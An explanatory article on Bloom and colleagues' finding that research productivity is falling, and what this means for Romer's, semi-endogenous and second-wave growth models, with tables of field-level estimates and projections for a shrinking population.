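# Nicholas Bloom's finding of declining research productivity and semi-endogenous growth theory

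## How growth models link research to economic growth

In the economics of growth, research productivity is the growth rate of technology divided by the number of researchers working to advance it. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2017, published in the *American Economic Review* in 2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb showed that it has been falling for decades in the United States, both in the economy as a whole and almost everywhere they looked within it. For example, doubling the density of computer chips took about 18 times as many researchers by the mid-2010s as in the early 1970s. Most recent growth models assumed that research productivity was constant, and their conclusion that governments can permanently change how fast an economy grows depends on that assumption.

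### Technology and nonrival ideas

Economists measure an economy's technology by its total factor productivity (TFP), written A, which is output per combined unit of labour and capital. If a country employs 1% more workers and 1% more machines and produces 3% more goods, its TFP has grown by roughly 2%. Robert Solow showed in the 1950s that accumulating machines cannot sustain growth by itself, because each additional machine adds less output than the last. Lasting growth has to come from A. But Solow's model took the growth rate of A as given, and Jones recalls in *Paul Romer* (2019) that the conventional view in the early 1980s was still that nothing else in the economy could influence A.

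Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, traced the growth of A to people who look for new ideas because they expect to profit from them. His argument starts from what he called the nonrivalry of ideas, meaning that any number of people can use the same idea at once. A machine or an hour of a surgeon's time is rival, because one person's use of it keeps others from using it.

In Romer's example, a firm spends 10,000 hours of engineering on the design of a 20-megabyte disk drive, then makes 100,000 drives a year in one factory. To double its output, it needs a second factory and a second workforce, but it can reuse the design. If 20,000 hours of engineering would have produced a 30-megabyte drive, then doubling the engineering as well as the factories and workers would triple the amount of storage the firm makes. Production therefore has constant returns to rival inputs, such as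 factories and workers, and increasing returns to rival inputs and ideas together.

Income per person depends on the total stock of ideas because ideas are nonrival, meaning that any number of people can use the same idea at once. A million workers need a million computers, but one spreadsheet program can serve them all. Nonrivalry also explains why profit matters. A firm that sold its product at the cost of making it would never recover the cost of the design, so it needs some market power, such as that from a patent, and how much research it does depends on the profit it expects.

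### Three equations for the growth of A

An idea production function is the equation for how fast A grows with a given amount of research. Romer's amounts to

Ȧ/A = θS

Here Ȧ is the increase in A per year, Ȧ/A is the growth rate of A, θ is a constant, and S is the amount of research. Romer measured research in human capital. Bloom and colleagues divide research spending by the wage of skilled workers and call the result the effective number of researchers. They define an idea as a proportional improvement in productivity, so a steady flow of ideas means steady exponential growth. They say a more accurate title for their paper would have been "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?"

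Research productivity in this equation is θ, which never changes, a strong assumption about how knowledge builds on itself. Multiplying both sides by A gives Ȧ = θSA, so the same researcher adds twice as much to A once A is twice as large. Romer expected some effect of this kind because an engineer today can use a century of discoveries that were unavailable to an equally educated engineer a hundred years ago. But he did not derive the exact proportionality, and he wrote that unbounded growth was "more like an assumption than a result of the model". He saw no evidence in recent history that opportunities for research were diminishing, and he considered this an empirical question that this kind of theory could not resolve.

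Jones (1995), in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, dropped the proportionality. In the notation of his later work, the equation becomes

Ȧ/A = θSA^(−β), with β greater than zero

Research productivity is now θA^(−β), so it falls by about β percent whenever A rises by one percent. Economists call this kind of growth semi-endogenous. β can be positive even if old knowledge does not make new knowledge harder to produce. If β is between zero and one, a researcher adds a larger absolute amount to A as knowledge accumulates, but a smaller percentage. If β is above one, the absolute additions shrink too.

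Samuel Kortum in 1997 and Paul Segerstrom in 1998 derived much the same equation from different models. In Kortum's model, research is a series of random draws from a pool of possible techniques. A draw is useful only if it beats the best technique so far, so useful draws become rarer as the best technique improves. Jones (2023) shows in the slides *How I Work and Other Random Points* that when the upper tail of the pool follows a power law, β is the thinness of that tail. Segerstrom's model has a ladder of product quality. Each rung raises quality by the same percentage, but higher rungs take more research to reach.

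A third group of models, the second-wave endogenous growth models, keeps Romer's equation and applies it to each product separately:

Ȧᵢ/Aᵢ = θSᵢ, where Sᵢ = S/N

Aᵢ is the quality of product i, Sᵢ the number of researchers improving it, and N the number of products, which grows in proportion to population. *Growth without Scale Effects* (Young 1998), *Schumpeterian Growth without Scale Effects* (Dinopoulos and Thompson 1998) and *Steady endogenous growth with population and R & D inputs growing* (Howitt 1999) all present models of this type. Pietro Peretto also built one in 1998. Economists usually class these models, like Romer's, as fully endogenous because a constant number of researchers is enough to sustain constant exponential growth.

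### What happens when the number of researchers doubles

Suppose 1,000 researchers produce 2% economic growth a year, and then the population doubles, raising their number to 2,000. In Romer's model, growth rises to 4% a year and stays there. Another doubling would raise it to 8%. The prediction that a larger research population makes the economy grow faster is called the scale effect.

In the semi-endogenous case, growth could have been steady at 2% before the doubling only if the number of researchers was already rising by 2β percent a year to make up for falling research productivity. When the doubling comes on top of that trend, growth jumps to 4%. But A now rises faster than before, so research productivity also falls faster, and growth sinks back towards 2%. The level of technology, A, still ends up twice as high as it would otherwise have been if β is 1, and about 26% higher if β is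 3.

In the second-wave case, the 1,000 researchers work on 100 products, with ten on each. After the population doubles, the number of products eventually rises to 200. Each product still has ten researchers and still improves by 2% a year. Consumers also get a one-time gain from the greater variety.

| Growth of A, % a year | At the doubling | After 20 years | After 50 years | After 100 years |
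|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romer | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Semi-endogenous, β = 0.2 | 4.0 | 3.7 | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| Semi-endogenous, β = 1 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 2.1 |
| Semi-endogenous, β = 3 | 4.0 | 2.4 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| Second-wave, products already adjusted | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The semi-endogenous rows use a formula from Jones (2021), *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, for how long a boost to growth takes to fade by half. This time depends heavily on β, from about seven years if β is 3 to about a century if β is 0.2. When β is low, a temporary effect on growth can therefore last longer than a human lifetime.

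### Why subsidies depend on research productivity

Growth equals research productivity times the number of researchers. If research productivity is constant, a subsidy that permanently raises the number of researchers by 10% raises growth from 2% to 2.2% for good. After a century, A is about 22% higher than it would have been, and the gap keeps widening. If β equals 1, the extra ideas make further ones harder to find, and the gap levels off at 10%.

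Conversely, if a lasting increase in research always brings a lasting increase in growth, then research productivity cannot be falling as A accumulates. Bloom and colleagues so treat the claims that research productivity is constant and that sustained research subsidies permanently raise growth as "equivalent statements". Measuring research productivity therefore tests whether such subsidies permanently raise growth.

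In second-wave models, growth depends on research per product, so a subsidy raises growth only if it puts more researchers on each product. Research subsidies raise growth in Howitt's model but not in Young's, at least when they are proportional subsidies to all innovation. Such subsidies make innovating more profitable, so new products appear until the extra profit is gone, and research on each product stays the same. Dinopoulos and Thompson extended Young's model and overturned some of his policy conclusions.

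### The aggregate evidence against Romer's equation

Romer had assumed a fixed population and a fixed stock of human capital. In a real economy both grow, and his equation then implies that economic growth should keep accelerating. Jones (1995), in *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models*, looked for this acceleration and did not find it. He fitted a straight trend to the logarithm of American income per person from 1880 to 1929 and extended it to 1987. The forecast was only about 5% too high. Growth averaged 1.81% a year up to 1929 and 1.75% afterwards.

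Research had meanwhile expanded. The United States had fewer than 200,000 scientists and engineers in research and development in 1950 and almost a million by the late 1980s. Japan's number rose from about 120,000 in 1965 to over 400,000 in 1987. Over the same years, TFP growth showed no clear trend in the United States or Germany and declined in France and Japan.

Jones acknowledged that average growth rates are noisy. His 95% confidence interval for the change in American growth between 1880–1929 and 1950–1987 ran from −1.69 to +1.88 percentage points, so a sizeable increase was possible. But Romer's equation implies a much larger one, since a fivefold rise in research would have turned 2% growth into 10%. Treating the four countries as a single unit, on the grounds that ideas cross borders, does little to help the equation, because the number of researchers rose in each country and therefore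 in total. The equation could still hold if some other force had been pulling growth down at just the right pace, but Jones thought this explanation ad hoc.

Jones's own remedy was to make β positive. This reconciles steady growth with a rising number of researchers, but it gives up the result that had made the new growth theory attractive, that subsidies can change the long-run growth rate. In his model they affect only the long-run level of income. Young also objected that growth in Jones's model dies out without ever more research, so that Jones had removed the scale effect "only by purging all long-run growth from the model".

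### The second-wave reply

Young took his alternative from Seabury Gilfillan, a museum curator who wrote about invention in the 1930s. Gilfillan noticed that inventors tend to meet one need with many different devices. He found 20 ways of doing the job of James Watt's piston-rod guide and 18 radically different methods of contraception. Young argued that a larger market makes it profitable to develop more of these parallel solutions. Each solution then needs its own researchers to keep improving. Total research can therefore multiply while each product receives the same research effort and improves at the same pace as before.

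If researchers spread out over more products as their number grows, the aggregate figures are misleading. Dividing the economy's growth rate by its total number of researchers would show a steep fall in research productivity even if research on each product were as productive as before. Jones's evidence would still count against the original Romer model, but not against constant research productivity for each product or permanent effects of policy on growth.

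The reply depends on the number of products growing at exactly the same rate as population. Jones (1998) showed in *Growth* that if products multiply more slowly than people, the number of researchers per product keeps rising and the scale effect returns. If products multiply faster, research per product falls towards zero, and improvement within products fades out too. Second-wave models thus need two exact conditions, that β is zero within each product and that the number of products is strictly proportional to population, whereas Romer's needed only the first.

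This is a fair criticism of the theory's robustness, but it cannot show that the conditions fail. Young himself had considered departures from proportionality. Bloom and colleagues note that Peretto cites a large literature in which product variety and population grow together, over time and across countries. Jones conceded in 1998 that, without parameter estimates, nobody could say which class of models best described long-run growth.

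Aggregate data could not distinguish semi-endogenous models from second-wave models, because both fit steady growth alongside a rising number of researchers equally well. The models differ on individual products. If ten researchers keep working on one crop or one kind of chip, it improves by the same percentage every year in a second-wave model, but by a shrinking percentage in a semi-endogenous model.

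In a 2023 slide, Jones says he wrote *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* in response to Howitt, Peretto, Young and others, who had suggested that research productivity might be constant within every product. According to the slide, the way to address their concern was to study the product-level equation directly. That meant finding products with several decades of data on both improvement and research spending, then dividing each product's growth rate by the effective number of researchers working on it.

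## What the measurements show and whether they favour semi-endogenous growth

Bloom and colleagues measured improvement by the growth rate of a key quantity in each field, such as the number of transistors on a chip or corn yield per acre. They calculated the effective number of researchers by dividing research spending by the average income of American men with a college degree.

### Why they divided by wages

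Fully endogenous models predict that a constant number of researchers will produce a constant growth rate, so a test of them has to measure research by the number of researchers. Adjusting research spending for inflation is not enough, because spending also rises with real wages. Suppose a laboratory keeps the same staff while A, real wages and its real budget all grow by 2% a year. Dividing the growth rate of A by the real budget would show research productivity halving every 35 years, even if Romer's equation were exactly right.

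The method also works when laboratories buy equipment as well as labour. In models of that kind the idea production function is Ȧ = θR, where R is research spending measured in output. Dividing by A, and bringing in the wage w, gives

Ȧ/A = (θw/A) × (R/w)

R/w is the effective number of researchers, and θw/A is research productivity. In steady growth, w and A rise at the same rate, so research productivity stays constant. A long decline in measured research productivity therefore contradicts the model.

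Wages also partly correct for talent. If firms hire the best researchers first, later recruits earn less and add less to the count. However, college attendance has risen, and if the average graduate has become less able, the wage series understates the price of a given level of talent and so overstates the growth of research effort. Bloom and colleagues repeated their calculations with GDP per person in place of the wage and got similar results. They also allowed for duplicated work by assuming that twice as many researchers produce only about 68% more ideas. Research productivity then falls by about 4% a year instead of 5% for the whole economy, and by 5.1% instead of 6.8% for chips.

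### Results for the economy, chips, crops, medicine and firms

The research figure for the US economy covers investment in research and development, software, books, music and films. The effective number of researchers rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the early 21st century, and research productivity fell 41-fold. Most of the fall comes from the growth in the number of researchers, and slower TFP growth accounts for less than a factor of two. Research productivity fell eightfold between the 1960s and the 2000s, despite a slight rise in the 1990s, when TFP growth recovered.

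The best-measured product is the computer chip. By Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, or grows 35% a year. Bloom and colleagues added up the relevant research of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 makers of chip-making equipment, and found that it rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. If research productivity had been constant, the growth rate of the transistor count would also have risen 18-fold, but it hardly changed.

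The size of the decline depends on whose research is counted, ranging from eightfold on the narrowest industry-wide measure to 26-fold on the broadest. Counting Intel alone would give a 347-fold decline, but Intel did only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971, so this figure mostly reflects the growth of one company. Missing research from the early years would exaggerate the decline, which is why "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" includes firms that have since faded, such as Fairchild. Useful discoveries from other fields would hide some of the decline by making chip research look more productive than it is.

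The table gives the annual change in research productivity in each field. Crops have two figures, one for each measure of research spending. For diseases, the first figure is based on scientific publications as the measure of research, and the second on clinical trials. Medicine has no β because its value would depend on the unit used to measure health.

| Field | Period | Change in research productivity, % a year | β |
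|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | 1930–2015 | −5.1 | 3.1 |
| Chip density | 1971–2014 | −6.8 | 0.2 |
| Corn | 1969–2009 | −9.9; −6.2 | 7.2; 4.5 |
| Soybeans | 1969–2009 | −7.3; −4.4 | 6.3; 3.8 |
| Cotton | 1969–2009 | −3.4; +1.3 | 2.5; −0.9 |
| Wheat | 1969–2009 | −6.1; −3.3 | 6.8; 3.7 |
| New drugs | 1970–2015 | −3.5 | |
| All cancers | 1975–2006 | −0.6; −5.7 | |
| Breast cancer | 1975–2006 | −6.1; −10.1 | |
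| Heart disease | 1968–2011 | −3.7; −7.2 | |
| Listed firms, by sales | three decades | −11.1 | 1.1 |

Bloom and colleagues slightly overstate their findings when they write in the abstract of their 2020 article that ideas are getting harder to find "everywhere we look". On one of the two measures, research productivity for cotton rose. For all cancers together, it barely fell when research was counted by publications, and correcting for duplicated work turns that decline into a small increase. Cancer research also became considerably more productive between 1975 and the mid-1980s, and then less productive. Bloom and colleagues suggest that in some areas ideas may get easier to find at first, a pattern that a single constant β cannot describe.

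Bloom and colleagues used data on listed firms to cover more of the economy than a handful of case studies could, and to test second-wave models in which each firm represents one product. If the number of chip makers grows, for example, research per firm could stay constant while the industry's total rises sharply. They compared each firm's research with its growth in sales, market value, employment or sales per worker. Research productivity fell in more than 85% of firms and was close to constant in fewer than 5%.

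The firm-level evidence is weaker than the case studies. Sales can grow for many reasons besides new ideas, and the main sample leaves out decades in which a firm shrank. Adding slow-growing and shrinking firms back, with their growth set to 1%, hardly changes the result. But firms that last for decades often grow fastest when they are young, so the ratio of their growth to their research effort could fall as they age even if ideas in their industry were as easy to find as ever.

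### Calculating β

β is the rate at which research productivity falls divided by the rate at which A rises. For chips, that is about 7/35, or 0.2. For the whole economy, research productivity falls by about 5% a year and TFP grows by about 1.5%, which gives just over 3. The published estimate is 3.1, and the 2017 draft had 3.4.

Chips have the lowest positive β in the table, yet their research productivity falls faster than that of the economy as a whole. A 1% improvement in chips makes the next improvement only 0.2% harder, but chips improve by 35% a year, so research productivity falls by 7% a year. Chips improve this fast because firms have greatly increased the number of researchers working on them. Bloom and colleagues attribute that increase to demand, since almost every industry can use better chips. If chips had the same β as the economy, the same expansion of research could have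 sustained density growth of only about 2% a year.

Comparisons of β between fields depend partly on the choice of unit. If engineers cared about a property of chips that grew half as fast as density, β for chips would be 0.4. That would still be far below the figure for the economy, but the 15-fold difference in the estimates does not mean that ideas are exactly 15 times harder to find outside the chip industry.

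### What the authors concluded about growth theory

Bloom and colleagues firmly reject constant research productivity. They write that the Moore's law data "resoundingly" reject it, and they regard the decline in productivity as a basic fact that growth models should explain. They are more cautious about the explanation, and in the 2017 draft they call semi-endogenous models "broadly consistent" with the evidence and "one possibility" for future work. Jones goes further in his 2023 slides, presenting the results under the heading "Evidence for Semi-Endogenous Growth".

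The joint paper's caution seems right. A semi-endogenous model predicts that research productivity falls because A rises. The measurements show only that productivity fell while A rose, and β is the ratio of the two trends. Anything else that made research less effective over the same decades would also produce a positive β. The results are still evidence for semi-endogenous growth, because the theory predicted them and its main rivals did not, but the strength of that evidence depends on how plausible the other explanations for the decline are.

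### More patents, less growth

One alternative is that researchers find as many ideas as before, but the economy gets less growth out of them. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, followed the patents of all US firms over 45 years. Patents per unit of research rose on average. Firms whose patenting grew faster also had faster growth in labour productivity, and this relationship stayed fairly steady. But the average growth of firms, after allowing for their patents, declined.

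Part of this disagreement is about what counts as an idea. Bloom and colleagues define ideas by their effect on productivity, so a patent that adds less to productivity contains less of an idea. Patent counts are an uncertain guide too, since firms can split an invention into more patents or patent smaller inventions. Bloom and colleagues also cite earlier research that found patents per research dollar falling.

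But the definition does not explain why growth fell. If patents had simply become more trivial, a given increase in patenting should bring less growth than it used to. Fort and colleagues found no such weakening. Their results suggest that something else has been lowering growth across firms, whether or not they patent more. That would count against attributing the whole decline to β, although it would not mean that research productivity is constant.

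One possible explanation is that knowledge becomes obsolete faster. *The Life Cycle of Ideas* (Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of US census data by Ando and others, which estimates that the returns to research in manufacturing firms have risen since the late 1970s. According to that study, knowledge also loses its value faster because technological rivalry has intensified. Each firm can then gain more from its research while the economy accumulates useful knowledge more slowly. An article in the magazine Asterisk argues instead that markets have become worse at turning innovations into productivity and that ideas may just be "harder to sell".

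### Defensive research and basic research

Firms may also spend more on research that was never meant to raise productivity. The 2017 draft by Bloom and colleagues mentions that established firms may have turned to "defensive" research to protect their markets, and that cuts in basic research may have made all other research less effective. In *Defensive Hiring and Creative Destruction*, Fernández-Villaverde, Yu and Zanetti (2025) model a version of the first idea, in which large firms hire researchers partly to keep them away from potential competitors. This works because the supply of researchers responds little to pay, so other firms can't easily find replacements. In American data, they find that more research spending by established firms is associated with less creative destruction and slower TFP growth in their sector.

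Defensive research is unlikely to explain the whole decline. If all chip researchers did useful work in 1971, and useful research is as productive now as it was then, 17 out of every 18 chip researchers would now have to contribute nothing to account for the 18-fold fall. If half of all American research were defensive today and none had been in the 1930s, the 41-fold decline would shrink to about 20-fold, and β for the economy would fall from 3.1 to about 2.5. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues also treat the two explanations as compatible. In their model, defensive hiring does more damage when ideas are harder to find.

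A decline in research productivity in other countries would also weaken explanations that rely on American institutions. The blog Nintil cites a 2020 study by Böeing and Hünermund that applied the same method outside the United States and found the same pattern.

### New products in place of exhausted ones

The most serious theoretical challenge is that, even with research productivity falling within every product, the economy might never run into the limits each product faces if new ones keep arriving. Photographic film, for example, improved for decades until there was little left to improve, but digital cameras opened up new possibilities.

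Bloom and colleagues anticipated this. They first considered the extreme case in which all growth comes from new products, and replied that economy-wide research productivity has also fallen sharply. But they conceded that research on new products could have constant productivity if the number of people doing it had stayed constant and all the increase in research had gone into improving existing products. They thought this unlikely, because they knew of no growth model that explained why a growing population would never assign more people to inventing new products.

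Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues (2026), in *Resetting the Innovation Clock*, combine falling research productivity with fully endogenous growth in another way. In their model, established firms improve each product until a random event ends all further progress on it, which happens after a little over four years on average with their parameter values. The product then falls behind and leaves the market. Meanwhile, new firms invent products that start at 87% of the current average quality and have fresh room for improvement.

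The number of products grows with population, so the number of people improving each product stays constant on average. Total research therefore grows without raising the economy's growth rate, as in the second-wave models. The model does not require the number of people inventing new products to stay constant, so it avoids the implausible part of the loophole.

The model's parameters were chosen to produce 2% growth a year. Of this, 0.33 percentage points come from greater product variety, which depends on population growth, and 1.67 points from better quality, which does not. A 10% subsidy for improving existing products raises long-run growth by almost half a percentage point. A 10% subsidy for inventing new ones lowers it by 0.43 points, because extra competitors reduce the profit from improving any one product. If governments cannot tell the two activities apart and subsidise both at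 the same rate, long-run growth does not change, as in a semi-endogenous model.

The result depends on the assumption that new products start at a fixed fraction of the current average quality. Aghion and colleagues acknowledge that their model would otherwise become semi-endogenous. They cite evidence that newer American factories are more productive than earlier ones were when they opened. But the model also assumes that inventing a product always takes the same amount of labour, however good existing products have become. It therefore keeps Romer's assumption of constant research productivity for inventing products, and ideas get harder to find only when firms improve them. Evidence that new products start out better is not enough to show that this assumption holds, because inventing them may have taken far more research.

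Moore's law gives some reason to doubt that replacing old products with new ones restores research productivity. Chip makers replaced their products many times between 1971 and 2014, and each generation gave engineers something new to improve, yet research productivity still fell 18-fold. The chip data cannot rule out that research productivity recovers when one entire technology replaces another.

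Aghion and colleagues looked for such renewal in economics in *The Life Cycle of Ideas*. They sorted more than 300,000 articles from 1950 to 2020 into 90 topics. A topic's share of publications typically rose, peaked and fell, and newer topics took its place while the total number of publications kept growing. This pattern is consistent with a field that renews itself. But publications do not measure progress, and their number grew by only 3.2% a year while the number of authors grew by 4.7%. Aghion and colleagues attribute that gap at least partly to economists publishing more in journals outside the sample.

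### If variety holds growth back

Second-wave models have the strange implication that a government could permanently raise growth by banning products. If it banned half of the 100 products in the earlier example, each remaining product would have 20 researchers instead of ten, and growth would rise from 2% to 4% a year. Consumers would lose some variety once, but the faster growth would eventually outweigh any such loss.

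*The Extreme Inefficiency of the Schumpeterian Solution to Scale Effects (2026)*, a Stanford working paper, estimates that under standard assumptions, permanently cutting product variety back to early modern levels would be worth as much as raising the level of income about a hundredfold. If that seems absurd, the spread of researchers over more products is probably not the main reason growth has failed to accelerate. Assuming that extra researchers on the same product add very little avoids this conclusion, but that assumption is empirically questionable according to the paper. It also removes most of the scale effect by itself, which leaves little for the growing number of products to explain.

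Second-wave theorists have to accept an implausibly large gain, though this does not refute the models, because markets can be very inefficient. Aghion and colleagues deal with a related problem by capping how fast any product can improve, and they thank Philip Trammell and Jones for pointing out the need for the cap.

### Tests with aggregate data

Economists have also tested the two theories against each other statistically, with conflicting results. Joonkyung Ha and Howitt argued in 2007 that American data favoured second-wave models, because growth in research had slowed since the 1950s without a matching slowdown in TFP growth, while research spending had remained a fairly stable share of GDP. Peter Kruse-Andersen later used data from 1953 to 2014 to estimate a model that included both theories as special cases, and his results favoured semi-endogenous growth.

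Aghion and colleagues explain why such tests have not ended the debate. Policies and market size may affect either the level of productivity or its long-run growth rate, and when the economy adjusts slowly, the two effects look alike for decades. They also cite Laincz and Peretto, who found that the number of American firms grows with population while research workers per firm stay roughly constant, as second-wave models predict. But in those models, constant research must also bring constant improvement in each product, and the evidence from chips and most crops contradicts this.

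## Growth that depends on a growing number of researchers

If ideas get harder to find as A rises, steady growth takes more and more researchers. Under the semi-endogenous idea production function, Ȧ/A = θSA^(−β), A grows at a constant rate only if the number of researchers, S, grows β times as fast as A.

### From research to population

Suppose A grows at a constant rate g. The left side of the equation is then constant, so the right side must be constant too. A^(−β) falls by about βg a year, and S has to grow at the same rate to make up for it. Therefore

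g = (growth rate of S)/β

With β = 3, research has to grow by 3% a year to sustain 1% growth in A. Bloom and colleagues wrote in their 2017 draft that research productivity in the US economy halves about every 13 years, so the country has to double its research effort that often to keep growing at the same rate. From the 1930s on, research effort doubled about every 16 years, and TFP growth slowed. Bloom and colleagues suggest that slower growth in research may also have contributed to the worldwide productivity slowdown of the early 21st century.

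The 13-year figure applies only at the present rate of growth. Research productivity falls because A rises, so it falls more slowly when growth is slower. If the number of researchers stopped rising, growth would gradually slow but never stop, and A would still rise without limit. Starting from 1% a year with β = 3, growth would fall to 0.25% after a century.

The number of researchers equals the population times the share of people who do research. That share cannot exceed 100%, so in the long run the number of researchers can grow only as fast as the population, at rate n. The long-run growth rate of A is therefore n/β.

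The share of people who do research can rise for a long time before it reaches its limit. Jones estimates that fewer than 10 million of the world's more than 7 billion people are researchers. Even with a constant population, research effort could grow by 4.3% a year, its average rate in the United States since the 1930s, for about a century before one person in ten was a researcher.

The formula also does not apply to individual countries. Singapore, for example, uses ideas from everywhere, so the relevant population is the combined population of all the countries that produce ideas.

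Jones thinks better researchers are unlikely to replace the need for more researchers. If each year of education makes a researcher 5% more productive and every generation gets 20 years of it, each generation is more productive than it would be without education, but no more productive than the one before. For quality to grow exponentially, people whose parents had twice as much human capital would have to learn twice as much per hour of study, and Jones sees essentially no evidence of that.

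His own theory also needs something that grows exponentially, namely population. He defends this assumption by pointing out that people, like dividing cells, reproduce in proportion to their number. This explains why a population can grow exponentially, but it doesn't show that people will have enough children for that to happen.

The derivation assumes that the economy settles into steady growth. Le Van, Nguyen-Trong and colleagues (2026), in *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles*, show that it may not if β is very high and knowledge becomes obsolete quickly. When knowledge rises above its trend, new ideas become so hard to find that they no longer replace obsolete ones. Knowledge then drops below trend, ideas become easier to find, and the cycle starts again. In their main example, half of all knowledge becomes obsolete each period, population grows by 10%, and steady growth breaks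 down once β exceeds about 4. With their standard parameters, under which knowledge loses only 2% of its value a year, they find that steady growth is stable at the measured American β of 3.1.

### What subsidies can still do

A subsidy that permanently doubles research raises growth only temporarily, as in the earlier example of a doubled population. With β = 3, A eventually ends up about 26% above its old path. If growth was 1% a year before the subsidy, A is about 10% above that path after 14 years and 21% above it after 50.

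Doubling research spending could still be a good bargain. Rich countries spend about 2–3% of GDP on research, according to Le Van and colleagues, so doubling it would cost another 2–3% of GDP a year and eventually raise output by about a quarter. But all the countries that produce ideas would have to take part, and the gain would be smaller if the money mostly raised researchers' pay.

When β is low, the boost fades so slowly that such a subsidy effectively raises the growth rate. With β = 0.2, the estimate for chips, doubling research would eventually raise A 32-fold.

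### Where American growth came from

American income per person has grown by 2% a year since the 1950s while the labour force grew by about 1%, which may seem odd if long-run growth comes only from population growth. Jones explains the difference with a rough accounting of the sources of growth.

| Source | Percentage points a year | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| More schooling | 0.5 | People can spend only part of their lives in school |
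| More people in work | 0.2 | The share cannot exceed 100% |
| Larger share of workers in research | 0.7 | The share cannot exceed 100% |
| Better allocation of talent | 0.3 | It ends when nothing is misallocated |
| Population growth | 0.3 | No limit while population grows |

Schooling rose by almost a year per decade during the 20th century, and each extra year raised output per worker by about 5%. The employment figure mainly reflects women taking paid jobs. The talent figure comes from research on falling discrimination against women and Black Americans. Jones gives the example of Sandra Day O'Connor, later a Supreme Court justice. She graduated third in her class at Stanford Law School in 1952, but the only job a private firm offered her was as a legal secretary.

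These changes raised income, but only population growth can keep raising it forever. Jones (2002) had already argued that rising schooling and research had kept American growth above its sustainable rate for decades. Schooling has since levelled off. If the other temporary sources run out too and population keeps growing by 1% a year, income per person will grow by only 0.3% a year and take about 230 years to double, instead of 35.

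This figure depends heavily on γ, the percentage by which income eventually rises when the number of researchers rises by 1%. If researchers do not duplicate each other's work and a 1% rise in A raises income by 1%, γ equals 1/β. A β of about 3 gives a γ of about 1/3, the value Jones assumes.

He has to assume a value for γ because the data do not determine it. After he subtracts the other sources, new ideas account for 1 percentage point of growth a year. With γ at 1/3, a labour force growing by 1% a year explains a third of that point. A rising research share has to explain the rest, so the share must have grown by 2% a year. If γ were higher, population growth would explain more of the point and the rising research share would explain less.

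Some estimates of γ are much higher. Jones cites estimates of 0.7 to 1.3 from a study of European immigration to the United States and 0.89 from a study of East Germans who settled in West Germany after the Second World War. With a γ of 0.89, long-run growth would be 0.9% a year instead of 0.3%. Jones suspects that such studies overstate γ, because some of one region's gain may be another's loss. Values above 1 are also hard to reconcile with his accounting, because population growth would then explain more than the whole contribution of ideas and the research share would have to have fallen.

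The prediction of a slowdown is therefore more secure than the figure of 0.3%. But the prediction still depends on semi-endogenous theory, which the accounting assumes and cannot test. Jones also acknowledges that he may have mismeasured schooling, research and misallocation.

### Slower growth in research

Research employment in the United States grew by 3.4% a year from 1981 to 2003 and by 2.1% a year from 2003 to 2018. In the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, the growth rate of research employment fell from 4.1% to 2.8%. Jones points out that if these slowdowns are permanent, long-run economic growth has to fall by the same proportion, about a third.

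When China and Russia are included, growth in research employment falls only from 3.2% to 3.0%. Which figure is more relevant depends on how much Chinese research produces ideas that are new to the world rather than helping China catch up, a question Jones leaves open.

### A shrinking population

Population growth is slowing too, and it may turn negative. A constant population requires slightly more than two children per woman. Between 2015 and 2020 the average was 1.8 in the United States, 1.7 in China and 1.3 in Italy and Spain. In *The End of Economic Growth?*, Jones (2022) worked out what happens to A if the number of people producing ideas shrinks forever.

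Suppose it falls by a constant rate η each year. The total amount of research that people will ever do is then finite. At η = 1%, it equals 100 years of research at today's level. Since A^β rises in proportion to the total research done so far, A approaches a ceiling:

A* = A₀(1 + βg/η)^(1/β)

Here A₀ is today's stock of ideas and g is its present growth rate. With β = 3 and both g and η at 1%, the term in brackets is 1 + 3 = 4. The cube root of 4 is 1.59, so A never rises more than 59% above its present level. With a constant population, A would reach that level after 100 years and keep rising. If the population shrank by 0.5% a year instead, the limit would be 91% above today's level.

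Half of the 59% gain would come in the first 49 years. Jones gives 85 to 133 years for his range of parameters, but his published formula does not produce those figures.

A also approaches a limit in Romer's model. With β at zero and the same rates, that limit is 2.7 times today's level. Constant research productivity is therefore not enough to sustain growth when the population is shrinking.

Jones calls this outcome the "Empty Planet", after a book on population decline by Darrell Bricker and John Ibbitson. In a discussion of the paper, Kortum (2022) imagined the last million people on earth and wrote that he was "not sure I care if they're only 2.7 times richer than us". This is a fair reply to the worry about income, since nobody in the model gets poorer. But Jones notes that living standards would eventually fall if knowledge were also lost at a steady rate.

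Governments could try to raise birth rates. Parents do not consider that their children's ideas will benefit everyone, so in Jones's model they have fewer children than would be best for society. But if governments wait too long, the decline can become permanent. As the population shrinks and knowledge accumulates, each additional person adds less to the growth of A. With Jones's parameters, once TFP growth has fallen below about 0.1% a year, even the best policy can no longer restore lasting growth.

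Jones stresses that none of this is a forecast. Groups with high birth rates could become most of the population, medicine could reduce mortality enough for the population to grow despite low fertility, or AI could take over the work of finding ideas.

### Untapped talent

The number of researchers can grow for a long time even if the population does not. The United States, Western Europe and Japan together have about a billion people, and China and India each have more than that. Jones thinks that economic development could multiply the world's researchers by three or even seven. If γ is 1/3, that would eventually raise incomes by 44% or 91%. If half of the gain came within a century, it would add 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points to annual growth.

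Rich countries also waste talent. Women made up less than 3% of American inventors in 1976 and less than 12% in 2016. Jean-Félix Brouillette, whose estimate Jones cites, finds that removing the barriers women face could add up to 0.3 percentage points a year to American growth over the next century. Other research has found that girls and children from poor neighbourhoods are less likely to become inventors because they meet fewer inventors while growing up, even when they do as well in mathematics as other children.

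If all these gains simply added to the 0.3 percentage points from population growth, income per person would grow by about 0.8% to 1% a year. That is well above 0.3%, but only half the rate Americans are used to. The gains would also be temporary, because a society can remove a barrier only once.

Bringing more talent into research would raise the limit that a shrinking population puts on A, but would not remove it. If the number of researchers tripled just before the population began to fall by 1% a year, A would end up 115% above today's level instead of 59%.

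### Growth with a constant population

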